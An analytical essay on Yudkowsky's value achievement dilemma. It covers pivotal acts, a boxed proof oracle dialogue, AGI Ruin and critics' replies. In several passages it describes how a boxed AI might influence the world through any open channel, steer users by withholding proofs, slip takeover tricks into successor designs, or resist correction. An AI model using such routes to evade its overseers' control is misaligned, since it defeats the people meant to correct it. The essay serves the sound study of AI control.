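# Yudkowsky's "value achievement dilemma" as a test for AI strategy plans

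## The question the dilemma asks, and what it assumes

The value achievement dilemma is the question of how intelligent life that began on Earth can achieve "an acceptable proportion of its potential value". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posed it in Arbital's *Value achievement dilemma* to place the better-known problem of AI alignment within a larger one. An aligned AI is one whose operation produces outcomes that are good by the standards its makers intend. Building such an AI is one possible answer to the dilemma, and any other answer must be powerful enough to achieve the same result. Yudkowsky therefore set two requirements for a plan. It must be easier or safer than the easiest useful form of alignment, and its success must open a clear path to a good outcome.

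Arbital began as an attempt to create a successor to Wikipedia and shut down in 2017. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, an introduction to a selection from the site, dates the site's writing on alignment to roughly 2015 to 2017. In February 2025 the team that runs LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, moved Arbital's public pages there with MIRI's help. Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words of those pages, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Earlier drafts of the dilemma page survive on LessWrong, and some of the revisions make it more cautious. Yudkowsky first wrote that a sufficiently advanced agent "will be" stable in its motivations, and later that this is "very likely". A later revision also added the idea that an AI might leave the whole problem unsolved and still change humanity's situation enough to matter. One draft summary describes the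 goal as "successfully turning the stars into a happy civilization", which suggests how much value Yudkowsky has in mind.

Yudkowsky arranges the problem as a tree, with the dilemma at the top:

- AI alignment: how to create AIs such that running them produces outcomes of acceptably high value for the world
  - Value alignment: how to create AIs that themselves want high-value events to happen
    - Value identification, or value learning: how to pinpoint those events in the AI's decision-making
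  - Corrigibility: how to create AIs that do not resist when people try to correct a mistake in them
  - Boxing and similar measures: how to limit the harm if an AI's behaviour leaves its expected bounds
- Intelligence amplification: how to create smarter humans, preferably without driving them insane or ending up with evil ones
- Value selection: what to put in the place of the word "value"

Value alignment is only one part of AI alignment, because an AI could be safe to run without sharing its makers' values. Its operators might correct it, confine it, or give it only limited jobs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most kinds of thinking that humans can, and a Task AGI is an AGI that carries out limited tasks for its operators and does not pursue goals of its own. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* illustrates the restraint this needs with an AI told to paint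 one car pink. The AI should do that and stop, and not go on to cover the galaxies with pink cars for a slightly higher score.

### The argument from two end states

Yudkowsky asks about the whole future, not only about the next dangerous AI, because of an argument that he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both suggested. It holds that intelligent life has two stable states, extinction and superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human). If intelligent life dies out, especially if it wrecks the ecosphere on the way, Earth seems unlikely to produce any more. If it becomes superintelligent, it will presumably spread through the universe and stay superintelligent for as long as physics allows. Every other state, including the present one, is temporary, and given enough time civilization will end up in one of the two stable states.

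The dilemma also assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent is very likely to keep its motivations, or at least the framework by which it revises them, because it judges any proposed change to itself by its current goals. An early draft on LessWrong named this argument after Gandhi. In the thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he currently does not want anyone killed.

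Together these steps imply that the goals in control at the transition to superintelligence determine what happens afterward. If those goals are a love of fun, or whatever the creators' civilization would endorse after full reflection, the future contains a great deal of value. If a misaligned AI is in control and has a worthless goal, such as the stock example of making paperclips, it pursues that goal forever. Once value is considered, the two states therefore become three outcomes: extinction, a future of paperclips, and a good future. The first two are both close to worthless. The first step does not guarantee this split, which depends on the claim about goals and on an unstated assumption that futures of intermediate value are rare or do not last.

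On Arbital, Yudkowsky names three dangers along the way. Careless builders (or, much less likely, malicious ones) may create an unaligned AI that undergoes an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid self-improvement. Engineered viruses may destroy so much of civilization that the remaining humans die out before they reach sufficiently advanced technology. Several powers armed with nanotechnology (machinery that works at the scale of molecules) may fight a war that extinguishes all life. Only the first danger comes from rival AI builders. An earlier summary listed "insane smart uploads" (enhanced copies of human minds, running on computers and gone mad) instead of the viruses.

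Three other routes are hopeful. Someone may directly create a fully aligned AGI that acts on its own, or a Task AGI powerful enough to avert the creation of hostile AIs. Or people may enhance human intelligence, perhaps by linking as many as 64 people through brain-computer interfaces, until there are humans both able and motivated to solve alignment. This last route still requires solving alignment, but with better people working on it. The Task AGI, as Yudkowsky describes it here, deals only with hostile AI, not with a virus or a nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky calls it a band-aid, and the argument from two end states is the reason to go further.

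### Why a careless rival matters

Careless builders would be a smaller worry if careful ones could normally expect to finish first. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that with equal resources they should expect to finish second. The claim compares two projects that have the same ideas about AGI and similar computing power. One hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other cuts every possible corner and produces an unaligned superintelligence. In the ordinary case, on this claim, the careful project needs at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project takes *T* years, the careful one takes at least

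*T* + min(*T*/2, 2) years.

A project that would take two years done carelessly would thus take at least three done carefully, and a six-year project would take at least eight. The minimum gap grows with the length of the careless project until it reaches two years for a four-year project, then stays there. A careful project loses the race unless it has a lead of that size or some way of stopping the others, which is what the Task AGI is for. The 25% bar is also low, because a project could spend all the extra time and still fail almost three times in four.

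The support for the figure comes mostly from engineering. Engineers test space probes exceptionally thoroughly because nobody can fix them after launch. Most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. NASA has produced almost entirely bug-free code for some projects, at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Surgeons could work faster if they were operating on large plants and it were acceptable to kill a tenth of them. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* also draws on the history of AI, where problems have tended to be harder than they looked. For example, researchers once gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project.

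Yudkowsky also gives a reason specific to AGI. Builders in a hurry will not understand their system well enough to know which part is about to fail, just as nobody knew in advance that the Space Shuttle's O-rings would be the part to behave unexpectedly. They therefore have to strengthen every part. They might build a second AI to inspect the first, refuse to run their code on rented servers, and have humans approve every major action, which limits the speed of the whole process.

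It is hard to dispute that safety takes extra time, other things equal, but Yudkowsky's estimate of how much is a guess, and he had a view on the question. He put the claim up for readers to vote on, introduced the 50% figure with "to the best of my knowledge", and closed by asking what the argument was missing. Some of the analogies concern money rather than time, and code that costs a hundred times as much per line need not take even 50% longer to write. The careless project is also an extreme case, and a rival that cut only some corners would have a smaller advantage.

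### Futures that nobody steers

The claim about goals concerns single agents, and a civilization of many competing agents is not obviously a single agent. The mix of goals within it can change even if no member changes its own goals, because members with some goals leave more copies of themselves than members with others. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines this possibility as an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

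Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew larger and they tended to win fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased, and most people would probably have rejected the change if anyone could have asked them. Something similar could happen to digital minds that copy and modify themselves to be better at their jobs. In Bostrom's extreme version, they stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete. Settlers spreading through space could also gradually lose out to those who use every resource to spread further.

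Assadi says three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or technology that favours defence so heavily that a group can ignore its competitors. If competition would certainly win when all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least the chance of no world government, times the chance of no strong coordination given that, times the chance of no strong defensive advantage given both. Assadi recommends no figures, but as an illustration, even odds at each step would give at least 12.5%, before allowing for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. Dismissing the possibility therefore takes great confidence that at least one of the three will come about.

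Yudkowsky's reply, which Assadi quotes from a 2022 essay, is that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". Advanced AIs might show each other their code, prove that they will keep their promises, and agree not to compete. The claim about goals would then apply to their agreement. Assadi doubts that this will be so easy. If such AIs resemble today's machine learning systems on a vast scale, their code may be no more transparent to them than human brains are to humans. Inspecting code is a weak guarantee in any case. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write innocent-looking software for verifying nuclear disarmament that would secretly cheat, and the winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead.

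Assadi still concedes much of Yudkowsky's picture. AGI might be what lets humanity choose its future, since AGIs need not die, could preserve complicated values through digital error correction, and could return to an earlier state if their goals drifted. How strongly an evolutionary future counts against the two-state argument also depends on how good that future would be, which Assadi leaves open. A bad one would be a fourth danger on Yudkowsky's list, and it could happen without a careless builder causing it.

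### Futures worth part of what they could be

Another objection accepts that the transition may fix the future's course but denies that the possible results fall into two groups. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) use the name Dichotomy for the view that possible futures cluster near zero value or near some high value, with little in between, whatever anyone does. If one immortal dictator ended up ruling everything, the value of the result could lie anywhere from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted. Bostrom defended something like Dichotomy by arguing that many civilizations, if they start out good enough, would draw ever closer to "the optimal track". But the dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of being changed by it. Different groups might also divide up the stars, with only some using their share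 well.

The difference can reverse a decision. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's cases, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would lock in authoritarian control that makes all future civilization 5% less valuable. If the full value of the future is 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99 and accepting it gives 95. Someone who considered only survival would accept the government, despite its lower expected value.

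MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, roughly compares the value of ensuring survival with the value of improving the futures in which we survive. Suppose the chance of surviving this century is 80%, and a surviving future is worth on average 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 2% of the best feasible value (20 points of probability, times 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% times the missing 90%), or 36 times as much. The inputs are close to MacAskill's own estimates, not measurements, and MacAskill grants that improving surviving futures may be harder. The 10% figure comes from MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's argument that a single flaw can remove most of a future's value. For example, a hundred billion people might be free and happy but have filled too little of the universe, or might mistreat a far larger population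 of digital minds. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit the odd consequence that one should sometimes hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction rather than a guaranteed future that seems wonderful.

The most persuasive reply to these critics is a reader's comment under *Against Maxipok*, the summary that MacAskill and Assadi posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter gives up strict Dichotomy and defends the weaker claim that most of the things that could become permanent and lead away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise available, so they would count as catastrophes in their own right. "Most" allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a good civilization and a useless one. MacAskill's 10% fits this reply fairly well. If good futures are a narrow target, a civilization that misses may well miss by a lot, in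 which case outcomes again fall mostly into Yudkowsky's two heaps, with some in between. Another commenter disputes the claim about goals, arguing that an AGI that keeps learning may come to understand its own concepts differently, so that goals with fixed wording change in meaning.

Yudkowsky's allies also accept that an outcome can achieve only part of the potential value. Nate Soares, a longtime colleague at MIRI, grades outcomes in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, using "strong utopia" for futures that realise at least 95% of their potential value and "weak utopia" for good ones that lose more than 5%. The dilemma also allows for degrees, since it is about achieving an "acceptable proportion" of the potential value, but Yudkowsky never fixes that proportion. He writes "most" in the one-line version of the question and "almost all" in the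 passage on what alignment is for. A plan that secured 60% of the stars for a flourishing civilization and permanently lost the rest would count as "most" but fall well short of "almost all".

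## The two conditions a plan must meet

Yudkowsky's two requirements are a test for anyone who proposes doing something other than building an aligned AI. To be the best alternative, according to Arbital, such a proposal must meet both:

1. It must be "genuinely easier or safer than the easiest (pivotal) form" of AI alignment.
2. It must change humanity's overall situation, "opening up a clear path to victory" from wherever its success leaves the world.

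"Pivotal" means, roughly, large enough to transform the chances of a good long-run future, so the first condition compares the plan with a modest form of alignment, such as a Task AGI that only stops hostile AIs. An alternative fails this condition if it is easier than building a perfect AI but harder than building a Task AGI. The second condition assumes the plan has worked and concerns what people could do next. The "or" in the first condition leaves a gap, because a plan that was much easier than alignment but also much more dangerous would still satisfy it.

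The test applies only to projects proposed as alternatives to aligned AI. Curing cancer is worth doing but doesn't have to pass, because nobody offers it as a replacement for alignment. A better tool for inspecting neural networks doesn't have to pass either, because it is part of the work on alignment. An early draft summary on LessWrong was stricter, counting a strategy as relevant to the dilemma only if success would be a game-changer. That would make most ordinary research irrelevant. In the later text, a project without a clear path to a good outcome is ruled out only as a substitute for solving alignment.

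### The AI that only answers questions

The main worked example is an invented conversation between Alice and Bob in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. The second half is only in note form, but the argument is easy to follow.

Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions, called an Oracle. She does not see why anyone would prefer a Genie, an AI that carries out orders in the world. Bob replies that an Oracle is safe only to the extent that its builders can give it a stable goal of answering questions and doing nothing else, which is hard to formalize. The restriction also reduces what the builders gain if they succeed. A Genie with nanotechnology could protect the world from other AIs, at least for a while. An Oracle could do the same by writing the code for a Genie, but then it would be no easier to build safely than the Genie. Bob therefore wants to know how much safety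 Alice gets for the usefulness she gives up. If the Oracle were only 0.01% safer, or 99.9% as difficult to build, the improvement would not justify the lost usefulness.

Alice responds by adding restrictions. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware or about humans. She limits its answers to a few bits, sent at a fixed time, which people could use to learn which of two policies would better get the world out of danger. All of Bob's objections reflect the worry that an AI much smarter than its builders may find a way to influence the world through any channel they leave open.

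In her final version, the AI produces only formal proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, and people choose the theorems in advance. A checking program reports 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. Thermite then destroys the checker, and nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this proof oracle might work but says it is now useless.

Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the oracle could take mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years. Bob, who speaks as a MIRI researcher, accepts that some fields would be decades ahead if they had had the oracle all along, but he estimates that his own would be "maybe a week or a month ahead". Most of the work at MIRI is thinking up the theorems. Its researchers almost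 never know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true, and when they do, the uncertainty lasts perhaps seven days.

Alice then offers to let the oracle suggest theorems, for example about the form of a "tiling agent" (roughly, an AI that can build successors with the same goals). That would speed up the slow part of the work, but it would also give the AI many ways to influence the design of later AIs, and Bob fears that it would slip in some trick that lets it take over. The original proof oracle thus meets the first condition but not the second, and Alice's change to meet the second makes it fail the first. The practical lesson on Arbital is that people should state exactly how they would use a restricted AI to save the world, because the use often turns out to be unsafe or to achieve little once the details are given.

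Bob's estimate is a guess about one institute's research in the mid-2010s. A field with a long list of precise conjectures would gain far more from the oracle. His verdict is also provisional, because Arbital's *Pivotal act* says MIRI would make the oracle a high research priority if a reader thought of a clever enough use for it.

Comments under the dialogue suggest that the oracle could do more than Alice and Bob realize. One describes it as equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Another points out that throwing away the solution hardly matters, because the users can ask whether there is a solution that starts with 1, fix the first digit accordingly, and go on to the second. About a thousand questions would recover a thousand-digit solution. The users could therefore obtain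 anything they can specify exactly and check, such as a computer program with some formally defined property.

This weakens the claim that the oracle is useless, but Bob's reason still applies. Nobody knows how to write a formula that a program satisfies only if it is safe to run, and finding that formula is much of the alignment problem. The method also brings back some of the danger, because a hostile AI could choose when to withhold proofs and so steer its users toward the solution it preferred. A 1 guarantees that a proof exists, but a 0 may only mean that the AI withheld one.

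### A genie that cannot recognize its rivals

An AI can also keep a great deal of power and still lack the one ability that a plan needs. An earlier draft of the dilemma page on LessWrong describes a Genie that is allowed to model only mindless material systems, not humans or other agents. Its operators would naturally ask it to build nanotechnology and use this to shut down every other AI project gently, for example by copying the software and then sealing the hardware. But a Genie that cannot model agents might be unable to tell computers training an AGI from computers forecasting the weather. The operators could point out the projects they knew about, but not the secret ones.

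They could still use the nanotechnology to heal the sick and feed the hungry. That would do great good in the ordinary sense, but other developers would go on building AI. The Genie could enhance human intelligence, one of the hopeful routes out of the dilemma, only if it could do so without modelling minds at all.

A slightly looser restriction reverses the verdict. The Genie in Arbital's *Pivotal act* is not allowed to model human minds in great detail, but it can work out how to build a device that scans brains and runs them as software. Its operators use the device to run fifty human researchers at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them about 27 years to work on alignment for each day that passes outside. They might still fail, but their chances would be far better than in an equal race with everyone else. A plan passes the second condition if its AI has even one good use, so proving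 that a plan fails requires proving that no good use exists. Usually we can say only that nobody has found one.

### The trade-off in numbers

Bob's question about how much safety Alice gets for how much usefulness can be put as a formula. Let *s* be the chance that a plan succeeds and *d* the chance that it causes a catastrophe. Let *w* be the chance of a good outcome after success, and *b* the chance of a good outcome if nothing changes. If a catastrophe rules out a good outcome and any other failure leaves things as they were, the plan's overall chance of a good outcome is

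*s* · *w* + (1 − *s* − *d*) · *b*.

The figures below are invented for illustration, with *b* at 0.10.

| Plan | *s* | *d* | *w* | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | – | – | – | 0.10 |
| Proof oracle | 0.9 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.109 |
| Powerful AI, risky | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Powerful AI, very risky | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.085 |

The oracle almost always works and never does harm, but its success barely matters. The risky AI is more than twice as good a choice, even though it causes a catastrophe half the time, because its successes are worth so much. This is Bob's case against Alice, and it is stronger still against an Oracle hardly any safer than a Genie. With *s* at 0.3, *d* at 0.5 and *w* at only 0.11, such an Oracle scores 0.053, about half as much as doing nothing.

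In the last row, the powerful AI is so dangerous that the oracle is the better plan. The oracle still fails the second condition, because moving from 0.10 to 0.11 does not open a clear path to anything. A yes-or-no test can therefore reject the better of two plans. Someone who applied it here would turn down a small, safe improvement and might go ahead with a gamble that is worse than doing nothing.

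Arbital's reply to this kind of criticism is that reasoning in categories would be unnecessary if people could "put solid numbers on the impact of each intervention", but that this is "an unlikely 'if'". The reply is convincing in the oracle's case, because the oracle's whole advantage over doing nothing is the difference between 0.10 and 0.11, and nobody can estimate the fate of civilization to within one percentage point. A difference between 0.10 and 0.80 would be clear even if the estimates were far off.

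It works less well as a defence of the powerful AI. Compared with doing nothing, a plan gains *s* · (*w* − *b*) and loses *d* · *b*. With these values of *w* and *b*, the powerful AI is worth building only if success is at least one seventh as likely as catastrophe. People might be able to judge that roughly without solid numbers, but the test does not require this judgment.

The comparison also depends on how bad the future looks if nothing changes. Suppose *b* is 0.50 and the oracle raises it to 0.51. The oracle then scores 0.509, while the risky AI from the third row scores 0.34, well below the 0.50 from doing nothing. Big gambles look attractive mainly to people who expect disaster otherwise. MIRI's *agi ruin*, a list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, shares this pessimism, arguing that there is no visible option of everyone retreating to safe, weak problems. But it also warns that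 failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. The first claim lowers *b*, which favours the gamble, but the second raises *d*, which counts against it.

On LessWrong too, a commenter under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* criticizes the sharp line between plans that matter and plans that do not as "an artificial and confusing discontinuity in the space of actions". One participant grants that a plan may not have to do everything by itself, but still wants it to belong to a set of plans that could work together. That amendment is reasonable, because ten projects that each added one percentage point to a 10% chance of success would double it, provided that the gains added up.

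### The Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

Alice wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and one now exists. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with Claude, the company's AI, and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Arbital had already listed proving it, along with curing cancer, among the events that would not transform humanity's prospects.

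The checking was much like the second half of Alice's design. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis in the exact form given in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checks ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. As Alice intended, people could be sure of the theorem without trusting the AI that had helped to find it. Unlike her, they kept the proof, because mathematicians hope to learn from it.

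The AI, however, was nothing like Alice's. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge says he guided the approach toward a combination of two ideas, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and suggested crucial steps. Claude is a general model, and it had the rich channel to a human researcher that Bob did not want an untrusted AI to have. The case therefore does not show whether a boxed proof oracle would be safe.

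Bob was right that the theorem would not save the world, since nobody could use it to stop a careless developer or align an AI. But this was easy to predict, because few people would have expected a result about prime numbers to restrain rival companies.

Claude's ability to find the proof may matter much more than the theorem. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods should work on anything people can definitely test, including "make AI better at making AI". He compares the news to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) likewise fears that little time remains to prevent an unaligned superintelligence. The theorem itself changed almost nothing in the formula, but Claude's ability to prove it may have lowered *b*.

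The speed of the advance supports their concern. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. It raised the share of the zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but Anthropic did not expect its techniques to lead to a full proof. Days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was still 2035. But the ability may not extend much beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, as the journalist Kai Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

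Josh Snider (2026) is more hopeful in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, arguing that an AI that can work through 175,000 files of Lean might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network, and so automate AI safety research. This is a better argument than Alice's, because Claude can also help decide what is worth proving, which her oracle could not. A commenter replies that the news is excellent only if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. If alignment is much harder, the same AI could speed up development of more powerful AIs long before it made lasting progress on making them safe.

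## How large a change must be: pivotal acts

Both of Yudkowsky's conditions depend on how strictly people use the word *pivotal*. The first compares a plan with the easiest pivotal form of alignment, and the second demands a change of about the same size. On Arbital, Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Nobody can check a prediction that far ahead. In practice, he looks at whether the act overturns the situation soon afterward, by securing a win or drastically raising the probability of one. The opposite is an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, which makes a large negative difference over the same timescale.

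When Yudkowsky defined "pivotal event" in 2015, the term also covered disasters, such as an unaligned AI taking over the universe. Few people used it at first. Raemon, who wrote *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, began hearing it only in 2020, and it spread after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. One of these, listed in LessWrong's index *Pivotal Acts*, is a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the researcher Richard Ngo dated 15 November 2021. The double meaning caused trouble in such discussions because how hard a pivotal act is depends greatly on whether destroying the world counts, since that seems much easier than saving it. The day after the dialogue appeared, a participant in the discussion rewrote the definition with Yudkowsky's agreement. "Pivotal" now applies only to good events, and "astronomically significant event" covers both kinds.

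### Why the term is guarded

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term because he expects people to stretch it to cover their own projects. *Guarded definition* gives the example of Alice, who studies how people choose food in supermarkets. She argues that people are part of nature, so their choices are natural selection, and a program in evolutionary biology should fund her paper. In response, Bob's group adopts the narrower term "ecologically natural selection" for cases such as birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then argued that supermarkets are ecologically natural selection too, that would be an "extreme discourtesy", because the group chose the term to exclude them.

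In AI, grants create the temptation. Suppose a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers money for "AI safety". An applicant would rather write about self-driving trucks putting drivers out of work, because they know how to finish that paper. Making an AI safe when it is smarter than its makers is harder and more unnerving. So the applicant argues that unemployment could slow the world economy, that slower growth could make countries more hostile, and that hostility could make an AI arms race harder to prevent.

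Yudkowsky objects that even if every step is true, each cause in the chain is only one of many. If drivers' jobs accounted for a tenth of the slowdown, the slowdown for a tenth of the hostility, and the hostility for a tenth of the arms race, those jobs would account for a thousandth of the arms race. A plan with several steps can still have a large effect. Fifty uploaded researchers would also help only indirectly, since they would still have to solve alignment and someone would have to use their solution. But they would be the only uploads in the world, and their work alone could decide whether the future has nearly all its potential value or almost none.

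An applicant could reply that the hard problems may be too hard for anyone to make progress on. Yudkowsky answers that this would justify the trucking paper only if no neglected, tractable work had a larger effect. That is fair, but the rule restricting the term "pivotal act" gives MIRI's researchers a say over whether a rival's plan qualifies, because a new case counts only if it clearly fits and the people who reserved the term agree that it does. One reader on LessWrong objected that a writer cannot make a usage rude just by declaring it so. Another commenter thought a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", would have needed less protection.

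### The deck of cards

To show how large a change has to be, Yudkowsky imagines a deck with a few aces and many other cards. The aces stand for superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Someone keeps dealing until an ace or another card that ends the game turns up.

If the deck is shuffled and only aces stop the game, every ace is equally likely to come first. With *R* red aces and *B* black ones, the chance of a good outcome is therefore

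*R* / (*R* + *B*).

If a deck has one red ace and nine black ones, the chance that the first ace dealt is red is 10%, regardless of how many other cards are in the deck or how fast they are dealt. Yudkowsky uses this to answer people who say that companies will build voice assistants instead of general AI because consumers want them. Voice assistants, chess programs and stock-trading systems are all cards other than aces, and however many of them companies release, research will still go on to produce an ace.

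A card that changes the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues. Yudkowsky hopes that uploading the researchers would have this effect. A joker that permanently kept all aces out of play would be astronomically significant, but not necessarily good, because it would rule out the red aces too. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable" but not pivotal. If the future is worth as much as Yudkowsky thinks, that one percentage point would matter far more than most things people do, so a project can be well worth doing without being pivotal. He does not say how to classify a card that raises the chance from 50% to 70%.

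Delaying AGI helps only if someone uses the extra time to make a good outcome more likely. This is why Raemon objects when people call any delay of a few years or decades a pivotal act. A commenter replies that a delay qualifies if it comes with a second plan for using the time to reach a good outcome. If that plan needs humanity to survive for six years after AGI arrives, a six-year delay is enough. Otherwise the delay must last as long as alignment takes. The commenter prefers an open-ended delay, since people who promise something very novel within a fixed number of years are often wrong.

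### What passes and what fails

Arbital has lists of events that pass, fail or fall on the borderline. Most of them fit into a few groups:

| Kind of change | Pivotal | Borderline | Not pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter people | The best enhanced humans are clearly smarter than anyone unenhanced | Widely used gene therapy gives everyone an IQ of at least 120 | An expensive treatment adds 5 IQ points, but works unreliably on people who are already very smart |
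| Control of AI | A Task AGI prevents all hostile superintelligences | A world government closely monitors dangerous technologies | – |
| Research | Fifty uploaded researchers work at 10,000 times normal speed | – | Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis |
| Ordinary benefits | – | – | Someone cures cancer, or makes a billion dollars on the stock market |

The row on intelligence shows how the standard differs from ordinary ideas of benefit. Raising everyone to an IQ of 120 would transform billions of lives, but it fails the test because it would do nothing for people already above that level, who presumably include most alignment researchers. Making a few people smarter than anyone has ever been passes, though it would directly help far fewer people. Yudkowsky does not explain why the world government is a borderline case, but a likely reason is that it could hold back dangerous AI for a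 time but would still need a way to reach a good future, and might collapse before it found one.

Similar technologies can also lead to opposite results. Uploading humans is on the list of pivotal acts, but scanning a human brain in enough detail to reveal the algorithms of the cortex is on the list of catastrophes if it quickly leads to an unaligned AI built on those algorithms.

Designers of limited AI therefore have to find a pivotal act that an AI could perform while remaining much safer than one that can do everything. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Yudkowsky's examples of perfectly safe "AIs" include Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

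### Why a safe AI may be too weak

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that no such compromise exists. Points 4 to 7 of the list make up a single argument:

1. People cannot avoid the danger just by deciding not to build AGI. AI chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.
2. A weak, safe system does not stop those others.
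3. While only one or a few developers have AGI, they must therefore use it to do something large enough to prevent anyone else from building an unaligned one.
4. No AI weak enough to be safe can do anything that large.
5. Someone therefore has to align an AI that is powerful enough to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky thinks an agreement among the largest developers would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software both stopped improving everywhere on Earth. Otherwise, AGI would keep getting cheaper until weaker groups could build it. His example of a safe system is a sponge, which never does anything dangerous but does not prevent a rival such as Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later.

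The fourth step is the most contentious. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot stop every other AGI project by themselves, because they face opponents about as capable as they are. They must therefore rely on an AI that can find solutions they could not, and he thinks such an AI would be too capable to be safe through weakness alone. He adds that an AI's abilities extend to tasks its developers did not intend, since any algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Developers also cannot teach an AI to build nanotechnology through a million harmless failures, because the attempts would be too expensive. The AI would have to apply skills learned in safe training to a dangerous task, and its alignment would have to carry over too.

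However, an AI can outperform every human at a task, such as chess, without being dangerous. Yudkowsky therefore needs the stronger claim that every act capable of stopping all rivals requires broad and dangerous abilities. He says that people have looked for a weak pivotal act without finding one, and concludes that "nothing like that exists". The failed search is some evidence for this, but much weaker evidence than he thinks, because a single overlooked act would prove him wrong.

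Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train most AI. He says he does not advocate this. The nanomachines that destroyed the chips would have to find them all over an extremely complicated world, which would make the task needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to mark a level of power slightly above what a real pivotal act would need. He also uses it to test new alignment methods, by asking how they would help align a system that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He gives this example instead of a real candidate because he believes that all known pivotal acts are outside the Overton window, the range of policies that the public will consider. Critics therefore have to take his word that a real pivotal act would need only slightly less power.

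### The least dangerous thinking

If the first AGI must do something large, its builders can still choose which act. According to Arbital's *Minimality principle*, they should choose the least dangerous plan that stops later AGIs from destroying the world, meaning the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI. Another plan may involve fewer actions that look risky. For example, persuading every government to ban AGI would involve no dangerous machinery, but an AI that could do it would have to understand and influence people extremely well, and its operators would have good reason to fear that ability. Designing a machine might require much less knowledge of people.

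The principle also applies inside the AI. Searching for strategies across every field of knowledge at once is more dangerous than searching within one field. The designers might therefore confine most of the AI's work to single fields. They would keep broader searches rare, require permission for each one, and check the results before the AI continued.

### Whether many moderate changes can be enough

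The alignment researcher Paul Christiano rejected the search for a single large act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list. He accepts much of the danger, including a good chance that powerful AI will permanently disempower humanity. But he thinks aligned AIs could greatly reduce the risk without any single pivotal act. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" (easy opportunities, such as unsecured computers) that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

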